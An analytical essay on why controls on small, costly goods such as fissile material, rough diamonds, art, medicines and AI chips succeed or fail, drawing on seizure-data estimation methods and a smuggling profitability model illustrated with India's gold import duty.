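# Value density and the enforcement of controls on small, costly goods, from diamonds to AI chips

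## The controlled goods and the three proposed predictors

Governments restrict who may own, sell or export many goods that are small, costly and easy to hide. These include fissile material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), rough diamonds, works of art, medicines, electronics with military uses and, since October 2022, the advanced chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these controls work much better than others. Three properties of the goods might explain the difference: how much a kilogram is worth, whether anyone can tell where an item has been, and how many people may lawfully buy it.

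Price and size alone cannot explain how much of a controlled good is smuggled. Rough diamonds and weapon-usable uranium are both compact and expensive, but traffickers move rough diamonds across borders in bulk every year, while weapon-usable uranium (uranium containing at least 20% of the fissile isotope uranium-235) rarely turns up for sale. This is partly because far more people want diamonds. Diamonds also have a large legal trade in which traffickers can hide illegal stones, and weapon-usable uranium has no comparable trade.

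### Four kinds of control

The goods fall under four legal arrangements, which differ in where the offence lies.

Private possession of weapon-usable uranium and plutonium is banned. Governments hold nearly all of it, along with a few licensed reactor operators, fuel companies and laboratories. Anyone else commits a crime simply by having it, so police don't have to prove where it came from or where it was going. Operators keep accounts of how much material each site holds and where it moves. In most countries, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is affiliated with the United Nations, check those accounts against the material on site.

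The Kimberley Process is an international scheme for controlling trade in rough diamonds. It began in 2003, after rebel armies in Africa had funded wars with diamonds. Member governments commit to certify the origin of each parcel they export and to refuse parcels that arrive without a certificate. The certificate describes the parcel, not the individual stones. Owning a rough diamond is legal, but moving it across a border without a certificate is an offence.

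For stolen art, the control is an ownership claim. The law gives the victim of a theft the right to recover the particular object stolen, and it punishes people who knowingly deal in that object. The claim can be enforced only after somebody recognises the work and matches it with the loss. National laws also differ on who owns the work once it has been resold. Common-law courts generally hold that a thief cannot pass on good title, but in some civil-law countries a buyer who acted in good faith may keep the work.

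Medicines require licences, as do AI chips and other dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). Regulators license the firms that make and sell medicines. Falsified medicines, which carry a false identity, composition or source, reach patients either outside the licensed firms or through a gap in their supply chain. For dual-use goods, an export licence covers a single sale or a class of sales. The seller applies, and officials decide based on the product, the destination and the customer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for worldwide limits on AI computing, would have officials weigh the type of chip, the buyer, the end use and the volume.

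An export licence is weakest after the sale. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the American chip rules rest on the assumption that someone can check who uses a chip after it ships, spot diversion through third countries, and stop restricted users from renting equivalent computing power or pooling weaker chips. Ansari judges that the rules themselves provide none of these abilities. Licences therefore typically fail through diversion, in which a lawfully sold good is passed to a user who is not allowed to have it.

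The kind of control depends on the good. A government can ban private possession only where hardly anyone has a lawful need for the good, and it uses licences where millions do. So any comparison of uranium with diamonds or chips is partly a comparison of legal regimes, which limits how much of the result we can attribute to the goods' own properties.

### Three properties and what each would predict

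Value density is a good's market value divided by its weight, in dollars per kilogram. A $1 million shipment weighs a tonne at $1,000 per kilogram but only one kilogram at $1 million per kilogram. The tonne needs a vehicle, a warehouse and probably a customs declaration, all of which an officer could notice, while the kilogram fits inside a coat. If value density matters most, interdiction (the seizure of a good before it reaches the forbidden user) should become rarer as value density rises, and diamonds, uranium and small artworks should all be hard to stop.

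Even the direction of this effect is open to doubt. Owners guard costly things more closely, and a state that fears a good will spend more on stopping each kilogram of it. Cheap, bulky goods are also smuggled in quantity. Gallien and Weigand's *The Routledge Handbook of Smuggling* has chapters on rice and petroleum products as well as cocaine. *Channeling Contraband*, a study of how states shape smuggling routes, describes warehouses on the river between Thailand and Malaysia from which boats carry T-shirts, rice and cooking oil within metres of the official crossings. The warehouse owners pay a flat monthly fee, and the security forces leave them alone. The weight of the cargo hardly matters when officials sell passage in this way.

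Traceability is the ability to tell where a particular item came from and who has held it. It requires both an identifying mark or feature and a record of the item's transfers, and many goods have only one. A serial number does not stop a parcel at a border unless an officer reads it and has a list to check it against. Traceability should therefore help detection (learning that an illegal transfer happened, often after delivery) more than interdiction. It should also hinder laundering, the mixing of illegal goods into lawful trade so that they can be sold openly, and buyers who fear later discovery should offer less.

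A legitimate buyer is a person or body that may lawfully own the good. Enforcement should get harder as the number of legitimate buyers grows. A trafficker needs only a plausible invoice when there are many, but when there are few, every offer to an outsider is suspicious, the outsider may be an undercover officer, and there is no lawful trade through which to launder the good. The number of legitimate buyers depends on law and politics as well as on the good. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most proliferation crises centered on opposing views of where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology lay, and that states drew that line by negotiation.

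Research on ordinary theft gives these expectations some support. *Understanding Theft of 'Hot Products'* (Bowers and Johnson, 2013), a guide for American police, sets out two checklists of what thieves favour. The older one covers goods that are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable, meaning easy to trade or sell. A later list for shoplifting adds "untraceable", as with a stolen bottle of whiskey, whose source is difficult to prove. The guide's scoring sheet for product security gives a valid means of unique identification three points, the most for any single feature. Bowers and Johnson also report strong links between the lawful second-hand trade and levels of theft, as one would expect if legitimate buyers provide cover for illegitimate sellers.

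According to the guide, theft also varies over a product's life cycle. A new and scarce product is hard to fence because a stolen one is easy to recognise. Thefts rise once the product reaches a mass market, then fall when nearly everyone owns one and the price has dropped. The same object can therefore go from hard to easy to fence without any change in its weight or design.

Theft is an imperfect model for export control. A thief takes goods from an unwilling owner, whereas diversion usually involves a willing seller, who may be deceived or may prefer not to ask questions. Criminology is more useful on whether manufacturers can change a good's properties. Tilley, Farrell and Clarke's *Target Suitability and the Crime Drop* treats improved security as central to the fall in crime in many countries. Manufacturers can add a lock, a tag or a registry much more easily than they can make a valuable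 good heavy.

The table shows the starting positions on two of the predictors. The third, value density, depends on dollar figures that vary widely within each category.

| Good | Kind of control | Legitimate buyers | Traceability of a single item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-usable uranium and plutonium | Ban on private possession | States and a few licensed operators | High: stock accounts, and a composition that laboratories can analyse |
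| Rough diamonds | Certificate of origin | Almost anyone in the trade | Low: parcels have papers, stones do not, and cutting changes the stone |
| Stolen art | Ownership claim | Only the owner, though the art market is open to all | High for a catalogued painting, low for an unrecorded antiquity |
| Falsified medicines | Licence to make and sell | None for the fake, millions for the product it imitates | Depends on codes on the pack |
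| Dual-use electronics | Export licence | Most firms outside the restricted destinations | Low for common components |
| AI chips | Export licence | Most firms outside the restricted destinations | Serial numbers, but no general duty to report location |

Legitimate buyers are hard to count for stolen art and falsified medicines. A customer who cannot detect the theft or falsification behaves as a legitimate buyer would, so the trafficker benefits from the number of people who believe they may lawfully buy. That number is close to the number of legitimate buyers for the genuine good. Counting only rightful holders, one for a stolen painting and none for a fake pill, would make both look as hard to sell as uranium.

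Diamonds and uranium differ in both traceability and the number of legitimate buyers, so comparing them cannot show which of the two matters. A famous painting helps separate these predictors because it is easy to identify but belongs to a category with an open market. If traceability is decisive, thieves should struggle to sell it. Ordinary electronics are worth far less per kilogram than diamonds and have a lawful market at least as open. If value density is decisive, customs officers should stop a larger share of diverted electronics than of smuggled diamonds. If the number of legitimate buyers is decisive, they should stop only a small share of either. Testing this requires estimates of both how much officers seized and how much got through, and the amount that got through is seldom known.

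### Why AI policy writers compare chips with fissile material

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Policy writers usually reserve the term for high-end data centre chips, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers train a model by running thousands of these chips together. Training produces the model's weights, which are a file of learned numbers. Anyone with the file can run the model, which takes far less computing power than training it.

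*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) made what became the standard case for controlling the chips. It argued that computing power, or "compute", is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy almost for free. Compute is physical, and the paper described it as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in a big building with a large power supply. It is excludable because whoever has the chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing capacity at once. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their performance. The concentrated supply chain strengthens all three properties. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the most advanced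 chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

An appendix to the paper compares chips with uranium. Mined ore is processed and enriched into reactor fuel or weapon material, much as fabricated chips are used to train models of lesser or greater capability. Both sequences are long, expensive and open to monitoring, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that the record-keeping, serial numbers and inspections used to track uranium could also track chips. They think chips have an advantage in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (a club of exporting states) controls has between 6 and 59. They also concede that the parallel is inexact, since chips do the processing and so are more like centrifuges than like uranium.

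The word "detectable", as Sastry and colleagues use it, describes a data centre full of working chips, which satellites and power companies can notice. A few dozen chips in a crate give off no such signal, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to find at ports than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Detectability therefore helps to govern compute at its destination but does little to help intercept chips on the way there. "Quantifiable" has a similar limit, because counting the chips that leave a factory does not establish who has them a year later.

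The other limit they acknowledge concerns the finished model. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material. But someone who obtains model weights can skip the training, which removes most of the need for chips. Value density also has no meaning for a file, because a file has no mass.

Later writers have mostly built on the comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several treat the chip supply chain as the counterpart of fissile material. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states that have not complied with IAEA safeguards. Under the agreement, countries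 that accept verifiable rules could buy advanced chips in large numbers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose licensing and tracking every AI chip and retiring old ones much as states dispose of nuclear material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for starting with location because governments could rule out secret, dangerous AI development if they could account for nearly all chips and verify that those chips were being used for something else.

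In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Kahn and Horowitz deny that AI has any excludable input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium, and call compute only the closest analogue. Part of the disagreement is over what excludability means. The holder of a chip can shut others out, as Sastry and colleagues say, but whether governments can keep a whole country from obtaining chips depends on how many lawful owners the chips could leak from. Hatz reports a related objection, that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. This puts chips closer to diamonds than to uranium in their number of legitimate buyers.

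Quantifiability has weakened as well. Ansari notes that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a given capability requires, so a fixed legal threshold becomes less effective. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that some techniques reach frontier capability without extra training by using more computing power when the model runs. Both developments make the number of chips a poorer guide to what their owner can do, though they don't make the chips harder to count.

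Chips and fissile material differ most in traceability. An IAEA inspector starts with a declared stock and looks for what is missing. American chip controls govern the sale but do not verify where the hardware ends up, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to authorise chips over mobile networks.

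## How enforcement success can be measured from seizure records

Underwood (2023) notes in *Using seizure data to measure the scope and scale of organized crime* that most analysis of illicit trade starts from the seizure records that police forces and customs services publish. Interpol, for example, announces seizure totals after its Pangea operations against illegal medicines. Such totals rise when smugglers move more goods, when officers search harder, or when governments report more of what they find.

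In 2016 authorities around the world confiscated 40 tons of ivory, the most since 1989, while elephant poaching in Africa was falling. The secretariat of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species released the figures, according to Inquirer's *CITES*, a 2017 news story. The secretariat's head thought border guards might have become more vigilant, but also that smuggling syndicates might be dumping their stocks because they expected tougher enforcement and more national bans. The first explanation would mean that officers were catching a larger share of the trade, and the second that smugglers were moving more ivory.

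Differences in seizure counts between countries are also hard to interpret. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports that China accounted for 1,548 of the 2,735 seizures of carved ivory worldwide in 2021–23 (EIA 2025). This could be because China has the largest illegal market, the busiest customs officers or the most complete reporting, and the count alone doesn't show which.

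The interdiction rate would be a better measure. It is

r / (r + x)

where r is the amount seized and x is the amount that got through. Agencies know r fairly well. They do not know x, because it consists of everything they missed. American officers seize some 15,000 drug loads a year at land crossings on the Mexican border, which Thompson (2021), in *Validating Deterrence Models for Scanning Technologies*, reports as somewhere between 10% and 20% of the traffic. At 20%, about 60,000 loads got through. At 10%, about 135,000 did. The seizure record is the same in both cases.

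Even a perfect estimate of the interdiction rate would leave out the smuggling that a control deterred. A control that deters everyone except the most capable smugglers could have a low interdiction rate and still work well. Thompson points out that measuring deterrence directly would require knowing about planned attempts that people abandoned because of the controls, and people rarely report those.

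### Prices and replacement cost

American cocaine enforcement in the 1980s showed that both seizures and the interdiction rate can mislead. *Quantity Illusions and Paradoxes of Drug Interdiction* (Reuter, 1988), a law review article, calculated that officers seized about 3% of the cocaine that smugglers tried to bring into the United States in 1981 (1.7 tonnes, with an estimated 53 tonnes getting through) and 17% in 1986 (27.2 tonnes, with 132 tonnes getting through). Yet cocaine was becoming cheaper and more plentiful. *Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon, found that the import price fell sharply over roughly the same years.

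This is partly because smugglers decide how well to protect each shipment. The wholesale price of a kilogram of cocaine in Colombia fell from $9,200 in 1983 to $7,500 in 1986. Reuter suggests that once a lost load was cheaper to replace, traffickers may have chosen cheaper, riskier ways to move it. If so, officers were catching a larger share partly because smugglers cared less about being caught. Smugglers can also change the number of seizures by changing the size of their loads. The average marijuana seizure by the US Coast Guard fell from ten tonnes in 1978 to five in 1986, after patrols increased. When loads are half as large, officers must find twice as many boats to stop the same weight.

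Reuter proposed measuring a seizure by what the smuggler must spend to replace it. In the mid-1980s it cost about $5,000 to replace a kilogram of cocaine seized in Bolivia and almost $45,000 to replace one seized in Chicago. Seizing a tonne in Bolivia therefore cost smugglers about as much as seizing 111 kilograms in Chicago, although it would appear nine times as large in an annual report that measured seizures by weight. Reuter called judging enforcement by weight "quantity illusion".

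The cost of replacing a seized load rises along the route because the price at each stage includes pay for risks already taken. Pilots, boat crews and wholesalers all want compensation for the chance of arrest or robbery, while growing and processing the drug accounted for only about 1% of its retail price. A smuggler who loses a load near the source loses little money because he has not yet paid most of the people who would have moved it. Reuter compares this with destroying a tank beside the factory, where the enemy can replace it for the cost of manufacture. Replacing a tank destroyed at the front costs more because the new one must also survive the journey there.

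This argument holds only if the good is cheap to make. An advanced AI chip is already expensive when it leaves its lawful seller, so a smuggler who loses one near the start of the route loses most of what it would be worth at the end. The weight seized is therefore a less misleading measure for chips than for cocaine.

Reuter and colleagues also simulated how smugglers would respond to tougher patrols. Their model gave cocaine smugglers eleven routes, ten of which had a 20% chance of seizure, and let them switch to safer or cheaper ones as conditions changed. When the chance of seizure rose to 50% on five routes, the quantity seized rose 58% and smuggling costs rose 38%. The cost of getting cocaine to the final user rose only about 4%, because smuggling made up roughly a tenth of the final price. Many of the model's inputs were the researchers' own judgments, so the exact percentages deserve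 little weight, but seizures rose so much more than the user's cost that the contrast would hold even if the estimates were considerably off.

Reuter and colleagues judged interdiction mainly by the gap between the export price and the import price. For goods with a lawful market, the nearest equivalent is the price premium, the extra that a forbidden buyer pays as a share of the lawful price. The premium also limits how high the interdiction rate can be. Suppose smugglers buy at the lawful price and officers seize a fraction q of what they ship. To deliver one unit, the smugglers must buy 1/(1 − q) units, so replacing losses adds q/(1 − q) to their costs. That is an extra 25% at an interdiction rate of 20%, and an extra 100% at 50%. The premium must also cover wages, bribes and profit, so if the premium is m, the interdiction rate cannot stay above m/(1 + m) for long without the smugglers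 losing money. A lasting premium of 25% would mean that officers were stopping at most a fifth of shipments.

The ceiling does not hold if smugglers steal the goods instead of buying them, or if a government covers their losses. Prices also respond to demand. Mongabay's *Pandemic-era slump in ivory and pangolin scale trafficking persists, report finds* (2025) reports that the price of raw ivory halved between 2018 and 2020 as China closed its domestic ivory markets. The price more likely fell because fewer people were buying than because smuggling had become easier, so a lower price does not necessarily mean weaker enforcement.

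Replacement cost suits a business that ships the same goods regularly. Thompson notes that a drug trafficking organisation treats a lost load as lost income, while nuclear smugglers are mostly opportunists and small groups whose venture ends after one detected attempt. Weapon-usable uranium also has no regular market that would establish a price, so anyone who wants an interdiction rate for it has to estimate x some other way.

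### Estimating uncontrolled nuclear material from 21 seizures

Stock accounts are too coarse to show how much uranium and plutonium has gone missing. The United States made or acquired 111,700 kg of plutonium and can account for 109,300 kg. There is no evidence that anyone stole the missing 2,400 kg, and most or all of it is probably measurement error, but the gap is over a hundred times the weight of all the weapon-usable material that authorities are publicly known to have seized.

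Stanev and Fetter's *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control* (2017) instead uses 21 well-documented seizures from between 1992 and 2015, most of them in the former Soviet Union and central Europe. These totalled 19.72 kg, of which 19.35 kg was highly enriched uranium and 0.37 kg was plutonium. The paper uses the same formula, r/(r + x), where r is the amount seized, rounded to 20 kg. Here, however, x is all the material that remains outside government control, whether or not anybody has delivered it to a buyer, so the result is better described as a recovery rate than as an interdiction rate.

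Stanev and Fetter began by assuming complete ignorance, with a uniform prior that made every recovery rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The probability that less than X kilograms remains at large is then X/(X + 20), which gives a 50% chance of less than 20 kg and a 75% chance of less than 60 kg. They also report a 90% chance of less than 120 kg, but their formula gives 86% and does not reach 90% until 180 kg. A larger problem is that the uniform prior is quite optimistic, because its average recovery rate is 50%, which is higher than police manage in most illegal markets. The calculation also ignores everything about the seizures except their total weight.

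Stanev and Fetter then replaced the uniform prior with one based on other illegal markets. They collected estimates of recovery rates for drugs, ivory, trafficked guns and stolen art, which ranged from 6–10% to 35–45%, and assumed that the nuclear rate probably lay in the same range. This raised their estimate of the amount at large, to a 50% chance that it was less than 65–95 kg and a 90% chance that it was less than 180–320 kg.

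Because the method relies on the assumption that police recover uranium about as often as cocaine or paintings, it cannot show whether they do better or worse with uranium. Stanev and Fetter justify the assumption partly by noting that stolen art and nuclear material are both small and well guarded, and that sellers of both struggle to find buyers. But a comparison between goods is supposed to test whether such properties make a good easier or harder to intercept.

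The binomial method estimates the share of smuggling attempts that end in seizure from the year-to-year variation in seizures. It assumes that smugglers make the same number of attempts every year and that each attempt has the same chance, q, of ending in a seizure. The yearly count would then never change if officers caught everything, but would vary by chance if they caught only a small fraction, with a variance nearly as large as its mean. In general, q equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance to the mean, so the seizure counts are enough to estimate it.

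Twenty-one cases were too few for this estimate, so Stanev and Fetter used seizures of all radioactive materials around the Black Sea from 1991 to 2012. The mean was 6.0 a year and the variance 8.1, which gave a negative probability of seizure because the counts varied more than the model allows. Leaving out 1994, the peak year with 15 seizures, raised the estimate to 24% but made the data look steadier than they were. With 1994 included and a correction for the excess variation, the estimate was about 15%.

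I doubt either figure deserves much confidence.

The method assumes that smuggling and policing stayed constant through the collapse of the Soviet Union and the recovery that followed, although changes in both are the main reason seizure counts are hard to interpret. It also assumes that police are as likely to find weapon-usable uranium as other radioactive material. Stanev and Fetter give two reasons to expect that they are less likely to find it. Highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive, so instruments detect it less easily, and smugglers who know its value should take more care. Both would make the true detection rate lower than the estimate and the amount at large greater.

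Stanev and Fetter's last method comes from biology. To count the fish in a lake, a researcher nets and tags 50, releases them, and later nets another 50. If five of the second catch have tags, about a tenth of the population is tagged, so the lake holds about 500 fish. Seized uranium is not released, so Stanev and Fetter treated two seizures from the same source as a capture and a recapture. They counted one such pair, a 1999 seizure in Rousse, Bulgaria, and a 2001 seizure in Paris. This gave a total of about 105 items, of which 21, or 20%, were seized.

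The estimate depends almost entirely on that single match. With two matches, the estimated total drops to about 71 items and the recovery rate rises to around 30%. With none, the estimated total has no upper limit. Stanev and Fetter list other possible matches among the Georgian and Czech cases, and they give a standard deviation of about 70 items, two-thirds of their estimate.

If the missing items weigh as much on average as the seized ones, 0.95 kg, the best estimate of what is still at large is about 80 kg. But no seizure in the list exceeded 5 kg, and larger parcels may have gone uncaught. To allow for them, Stanev and Fetter used a technique that Alan Turing and Irving Good developed for estimating the frequency of things not yet observed from the number of things observed only once. This raised the estimated chance that a parcel weighs over 5 kg from 0.2% to 9.5%, and the average weight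 to 2.13 kg. The estimate of material at large rose to between 90 and 250 kg, with a best guess of 180 kg. The IAEA treats 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as enough for a first weapon, so 250 kg would be enough for about ten. The best guess implies a recovery rate of only 10% by weight, half the rate by number of items.

A single disputed case can change these totals substantially. In 1998 Russian security services reported catching employees of a nuclear facility in Chelyabinsk who were trying to divert 18.5 kg. Including that case nearly doubles the amount seized and raises the best guess to 230 kg, within a range of 100 to 430 kg. Because the method multiplies the amount seized, more successful policing raises the estimate of what police have missed.

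Expert opinion offers a rough cross-check. Thompson cites a 2002 report by the US Congress's auditors in which an official estimated that a dedicated nuclear smuggler had a 90% chance of getting past the border controls of the official's own country. This is one person's guess about one country, made before most radiation monitors were in place, and it leaves out the police stings that produced some of the known seizures.

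### Correcting ivory seizures for policing and reporting

Ivory, unlike uranium, has a long record of seizures. The member states of CITES set up the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS) in 1997, and the wildlife-trade organisation TRAFFIC runs it. TRAFFIC (2022) analysed its 33,855 records covering 1989 to 2021, of which 30,875 were ivory seizures. Governments are supposed to report every ivory seizure, but while some do so automatically, others hardly report at all.

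Underwood, Burn and Milliken designed the method that ETIS uses to correct for differences in seizure and reporting rates in *Dissecting the Illegal Ivory Trade* (2013). They modelled the expected number of reported seizures in a country as the number of illegal transactions multiplied by the seizure rate (the share that officers stop) and the reporting rate (the share of those seizures that reaches the database). A country with 1,000 transactions, a 10% seizure rate and a 50% reporting rate would report 50 seizures. A country with 200 transactions and a rate of 50% for both would also report 50, although it has only a fifth as much illegal trade.

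Nobody can observe the seizure rate or the reporting rate directly, and comparable figures on police budgets and training do not exist for the 68 countries in the study. Underwood and colleagues therefore tested 14 proxies and kept the four that fitted the data best. For the seizure rate, they used a World Bank score for the rule of law and a "law enforcement ratio", the share of all seizures involving a country that the country made itself. A country gets a low ratio if ivory often passes through its ports undetected and is seized elsewhere. For the reporting rate, they used the country's record of filing annual reports to CITES and the share of its seizure records that came through active collection rather than by chance. The share from active collection had the largest effect of the four, so differences in how diligently people gathered the records distorted the raw data more than the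 measured differences in policing did.

Correcting seizure counts for differences in policing and reporting can reverse a comparison between countries. Cameroon reported far fewer small seizures of raw ivory than the United States because its policing was weak and its reporting patchy. After adjustment, its estimated number of transactions was similar to the American number in 1996–98 and increasingly higher afterwards. Across all countries, the adjusted index of illegal transactions roughly tripled between 1998 and 2011.

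Later versions of the law enforcement ratio corrected a bias. A country at the end of a smuggling route gets a high ratio partly because no country further along can seize the ivory its officers missed. CITES's *Report on the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS)* (2022) describes a "trade chain index" that adjusts for a country's place on the route. The ratio still leaves out shipments that nobody ever caught, which no such adjustment can correct.

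The corrected figures are still sensitive to unusual years. Governments reported 51,161 kg of seized ivory for 2019, about half of it from the three largest shipments in the database. In 2020 the pandemic disrupted smuggling, policing and reporting. The index shows a decline from a peak in 2014–15 if 2020 is included, but a rise between 2018 and 2019 if it is left out. CITES takes some reassurance from a separate programme that monitors the illegal killing of elephants, whose data also point to a decline in recent years and do not depend on seizures.

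Some governments distrust the corrections, partly because TRAFFIC, which runs the database, also campaigns on wildlife. *Review of the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS)* (Ponziani, 2021), an independent evaluation, found TRAFFIC objective in its use of the data. It also found that governments could read the analysis code but could not reproduce the results, because they did not have the detailed records needed to run it.

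The method yields only relative rates, which is its main limit for comparing goods. It can indicate that officers in one country stop a larger share of ivory than officers in another, or that trade has doubled since a base year, but not whether the share is 5% or 50%. Underwood and colleagues think it could work for other illicit goods, including drugs, if enough records exist. They had more than 11,000 ivory seizures, about five hundred times as many as the public record holds for weapon-usable uranium and plutonium.

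## Value per kilogram and the cost of smuggling

Value density is the easiest of the three predictors to measure, at least for regularly traded goods. Rough diamonds averaged $93.43 a carat in 2025, according to GJEPC's *Russia Still Leads in Rough Diamond Output, But Botswana's Value Jumps 45%*, an Indian trade body's summary of Kimberley Process figures. A kilogram is 5,000 carats, so a kilogram of rough diamonds was worth about $467,000. For gold, Hoffman (2026), in *Gold price trades near $3,720/oz after preliminary Consumer Sentiment rises to 55.7*, gives the price on December 4, and a kilogram is 32.15 troy ounces. GI-TOC's *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026), a bulletin from a research network on organised crime, puts wholesale cocaine in Belgium and the Netherlands at €15,000–16,000 per kilogram in 2025. GI-TOC's *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2024) puts wholesale heroin at €20,000–40,000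 per kilogram across the cities it surveyed.

The other rows of the table are rougher estimates. Licensed American growers have lately sold cannabis wholesale for around $1,000 a pound. Surveys for the charity Save the Elephants found raw ivory in China selling for about $2,100 per kilogram in 2014 and $730 in early 2017. Medicines have no typical price, so the table gives two extremes, a half-gram generic tablet at five cents and the hepatitis C pill Sovaldi, which weighs roughly a gram and cost $1,000 in the United States when it went on sale in 2013. The last column assumes that carrying a kilogram costs $100, many times the usual price of air freight.

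| Good | Price and conversion | Dollars per kilogram | $100 of transport as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough diamonds, 2025 | $93.43 a carat × 5,000 | 467,000 | 0.02% |
| Gold, December 2026 | $3,720 an ounce × 32.15 | 119,600 | 0.08% |
| Heroin, Europe, 2024 | €20,000–40,000 × 1.08 | 22,000–43,000 | 0.2–0.5% |
| Cocaine, Belgium and Netherlands, 2025 | €15,000–16,000 × 1.13 | 17,000–18,000 | 0.6% |
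| Cannabis, licensed US trade | $1,000 a pound × 2.2 | 2,200 | 4.5% |
| Raw ivory, China, 2014–17 | already per kilogram | 730–2,100 | 5–14% |
| Medicines | $0.05 per half gram to $1,000 per gram | 100–1,000,000 | 0.01–100% |

Averages hide how much value density varies within a good. Rough diamonds from the Democratic Republic of the Congo averaged $5.01 a carat, or about $25,000 per kilogram, a fifth of the price of gold. Namibian stones averaged $343.88 a carat, or $1.7 million per kilogram. Value density also rises along a smuggling route. Alfapress, an Albanian news outlet citing the United Nations, reports that a kilogram of cocaine costs about $1,400 in Colombia and about $39,000 wholesale in Western and Central Europe. The Belgian and Dutch price in the table is less than half that European average, but still about 12 times the Colombian price.

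Weapon-usable uranium and plutonium have no reliable price because they have no regular market. The prices in smuggling cases are what sellers asked, often of undercover officers. Stanev and Fetter note that hoaxes and scams are common in this trade, so some of those prices were for material the seller did not have. A government could calculate what it spent on enriching a kilogram of uranium, but that production cost is a poor guide to what an illicit buyer would pay.

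A unique painting has a price, at least on the day it sells, but dividing that price by its weight is meaningless, because half the canvas would not be worth half as much and nobody can buy a second kilogram of the same painting.

### When smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler buys one kilogram of a good at its lawful price of v dollars and pays c dollars to transport it. The people who handle it also charge f dollars per dollar of goods for the risk of arrest, so the smuggler spends v + c + fv in total.

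Officers seize the kilogram with probability s. If it gets through, a forbidden buyer pays v(1 + m), where m is the price premium. Average revenue is (1 − s)(1 + m)v, so smuggling pays when

(1 − s)(1 + m)v > v + c + fv

Dividing both sides by v gives

(1 − s)(1 + m) > 1 + c/v + f

Value density appears only in the term c/v. If transport costs $100 per kilogram, that term is below 1% for any good worth more than $10,000 per kilogram, including cocaine, heroin, gold and nearly all diamonds. Above that threshold, extra density hardly helps the smuggler. Diamonds are worth about four times as much per kilogram as gold, but their c/v is only 0.06 percentage points lower.

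The premium matters far more. Suppose f = 0.05, so that handlers want five cents of risk pay for each dollar of goods, and transport costs nothing. At a premium of 10%, smuggling breaks even when 1 − s = 1.05/1.10, so s is about 4.5%, and officers could make the trade unprofitable by stopping one shipment in 20. The break-even chance of seizure rises to 12.5% at a premium of 20%, and to 47.5% at a premium of 100%. At a premium of 5% or less, smuggling makes no profit even if officers seize nothing.

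Value density does matter below the threshold. At a premium of 10%, a smuggler carrying a good with the value density of cannabis would break even at a seizure rate of only 0.4%, because transport costs use up almost all of the margin. Those costs depend on the route, though, and are almost zero per kilogram for the rice that boats carry across the river between Thailand and Malaysia.

The weakest assumption is that risk pay rises in proportion to the value of the goods. A courier who faces the same prison term for either might want the same sum to carry a kilogram of gold as a kilogram of diamonds. If that sum were $5,000, it would add 4.2% to the cost of the gold and 1.1% to the cost of the diamonds, so value density would still matter well above $10,000 per kilogram.

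Risk pay is also hard to measure. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, treat it as a cost that dealers pass on to users, so tougher enforcement should raise prices. But the price of cocaine in the United States fell 75% between 1985 and 2005, while they think a seller's risk of prison plausibly rose more than fivefold. They still believe risk pay raises prices in the long run, but that a growing market can be out of balance for years. They also think enforcement is better at preventing a mass market from forming than at shrinking an existing one.

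For drugs, m is so large that these uncertainties rarely change the answer. A smuggler who buys cocaine for $1,400 a kilogram in Colombia and sells it for $17,500 in Antwerp could spend another $5,000 on transport and risk pay and still break even if 63% of shipments were seized. This fits the "calculated losses" that GI-TOC's sources describe, in which traffickers accept losing some consignments as long as enough cocaine arrives.

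### India's gold duty as a test of the premium

Gold smuggling into India is a good test of the condition because the government largely sets the premium. Gold is the same metal on both sides of the border, so a smuggler earns roughly the import duty, less any discount buyers want for gold without papers. The same calculation applies even though the premium comes from a tax rather than a ban on the buyer.

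India cut its duty on gold from 15% to 6% in July 2024. Reuters' *India's gold tariff hike fuels smuggling revival, squeezes banks and refiners* (2026) reports estimates by the World Gold Council, an industry body, that smugglers brought in 156.1 tonnes in 2023, 69.2 tonnes in 2024 and 20.4 tonnes in 2025. According to Business Standard's *Customs duty hike takes the shine off organised gold trade; smuggling rises* (2026), smuggling dropped from 24 to 3 tonnes within a quarter of the cut. The government raised the duty back to 15% in May 2026, and smuggling rose to about 50 tonnes in the third quarter, from about 3 tonnes a year earlier.

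The condition roughly fits both periods. With f = 0.05 and a premium of 6%, smuggling breaks even at a seizure rate of 0.9%, so even light policing would make it unprofitable. In the third quarter of 2026, gold in India sold for an average of $596 an ounce more than the international price of $4,262. This 14% premium raises the break-even rate to 7.9%.

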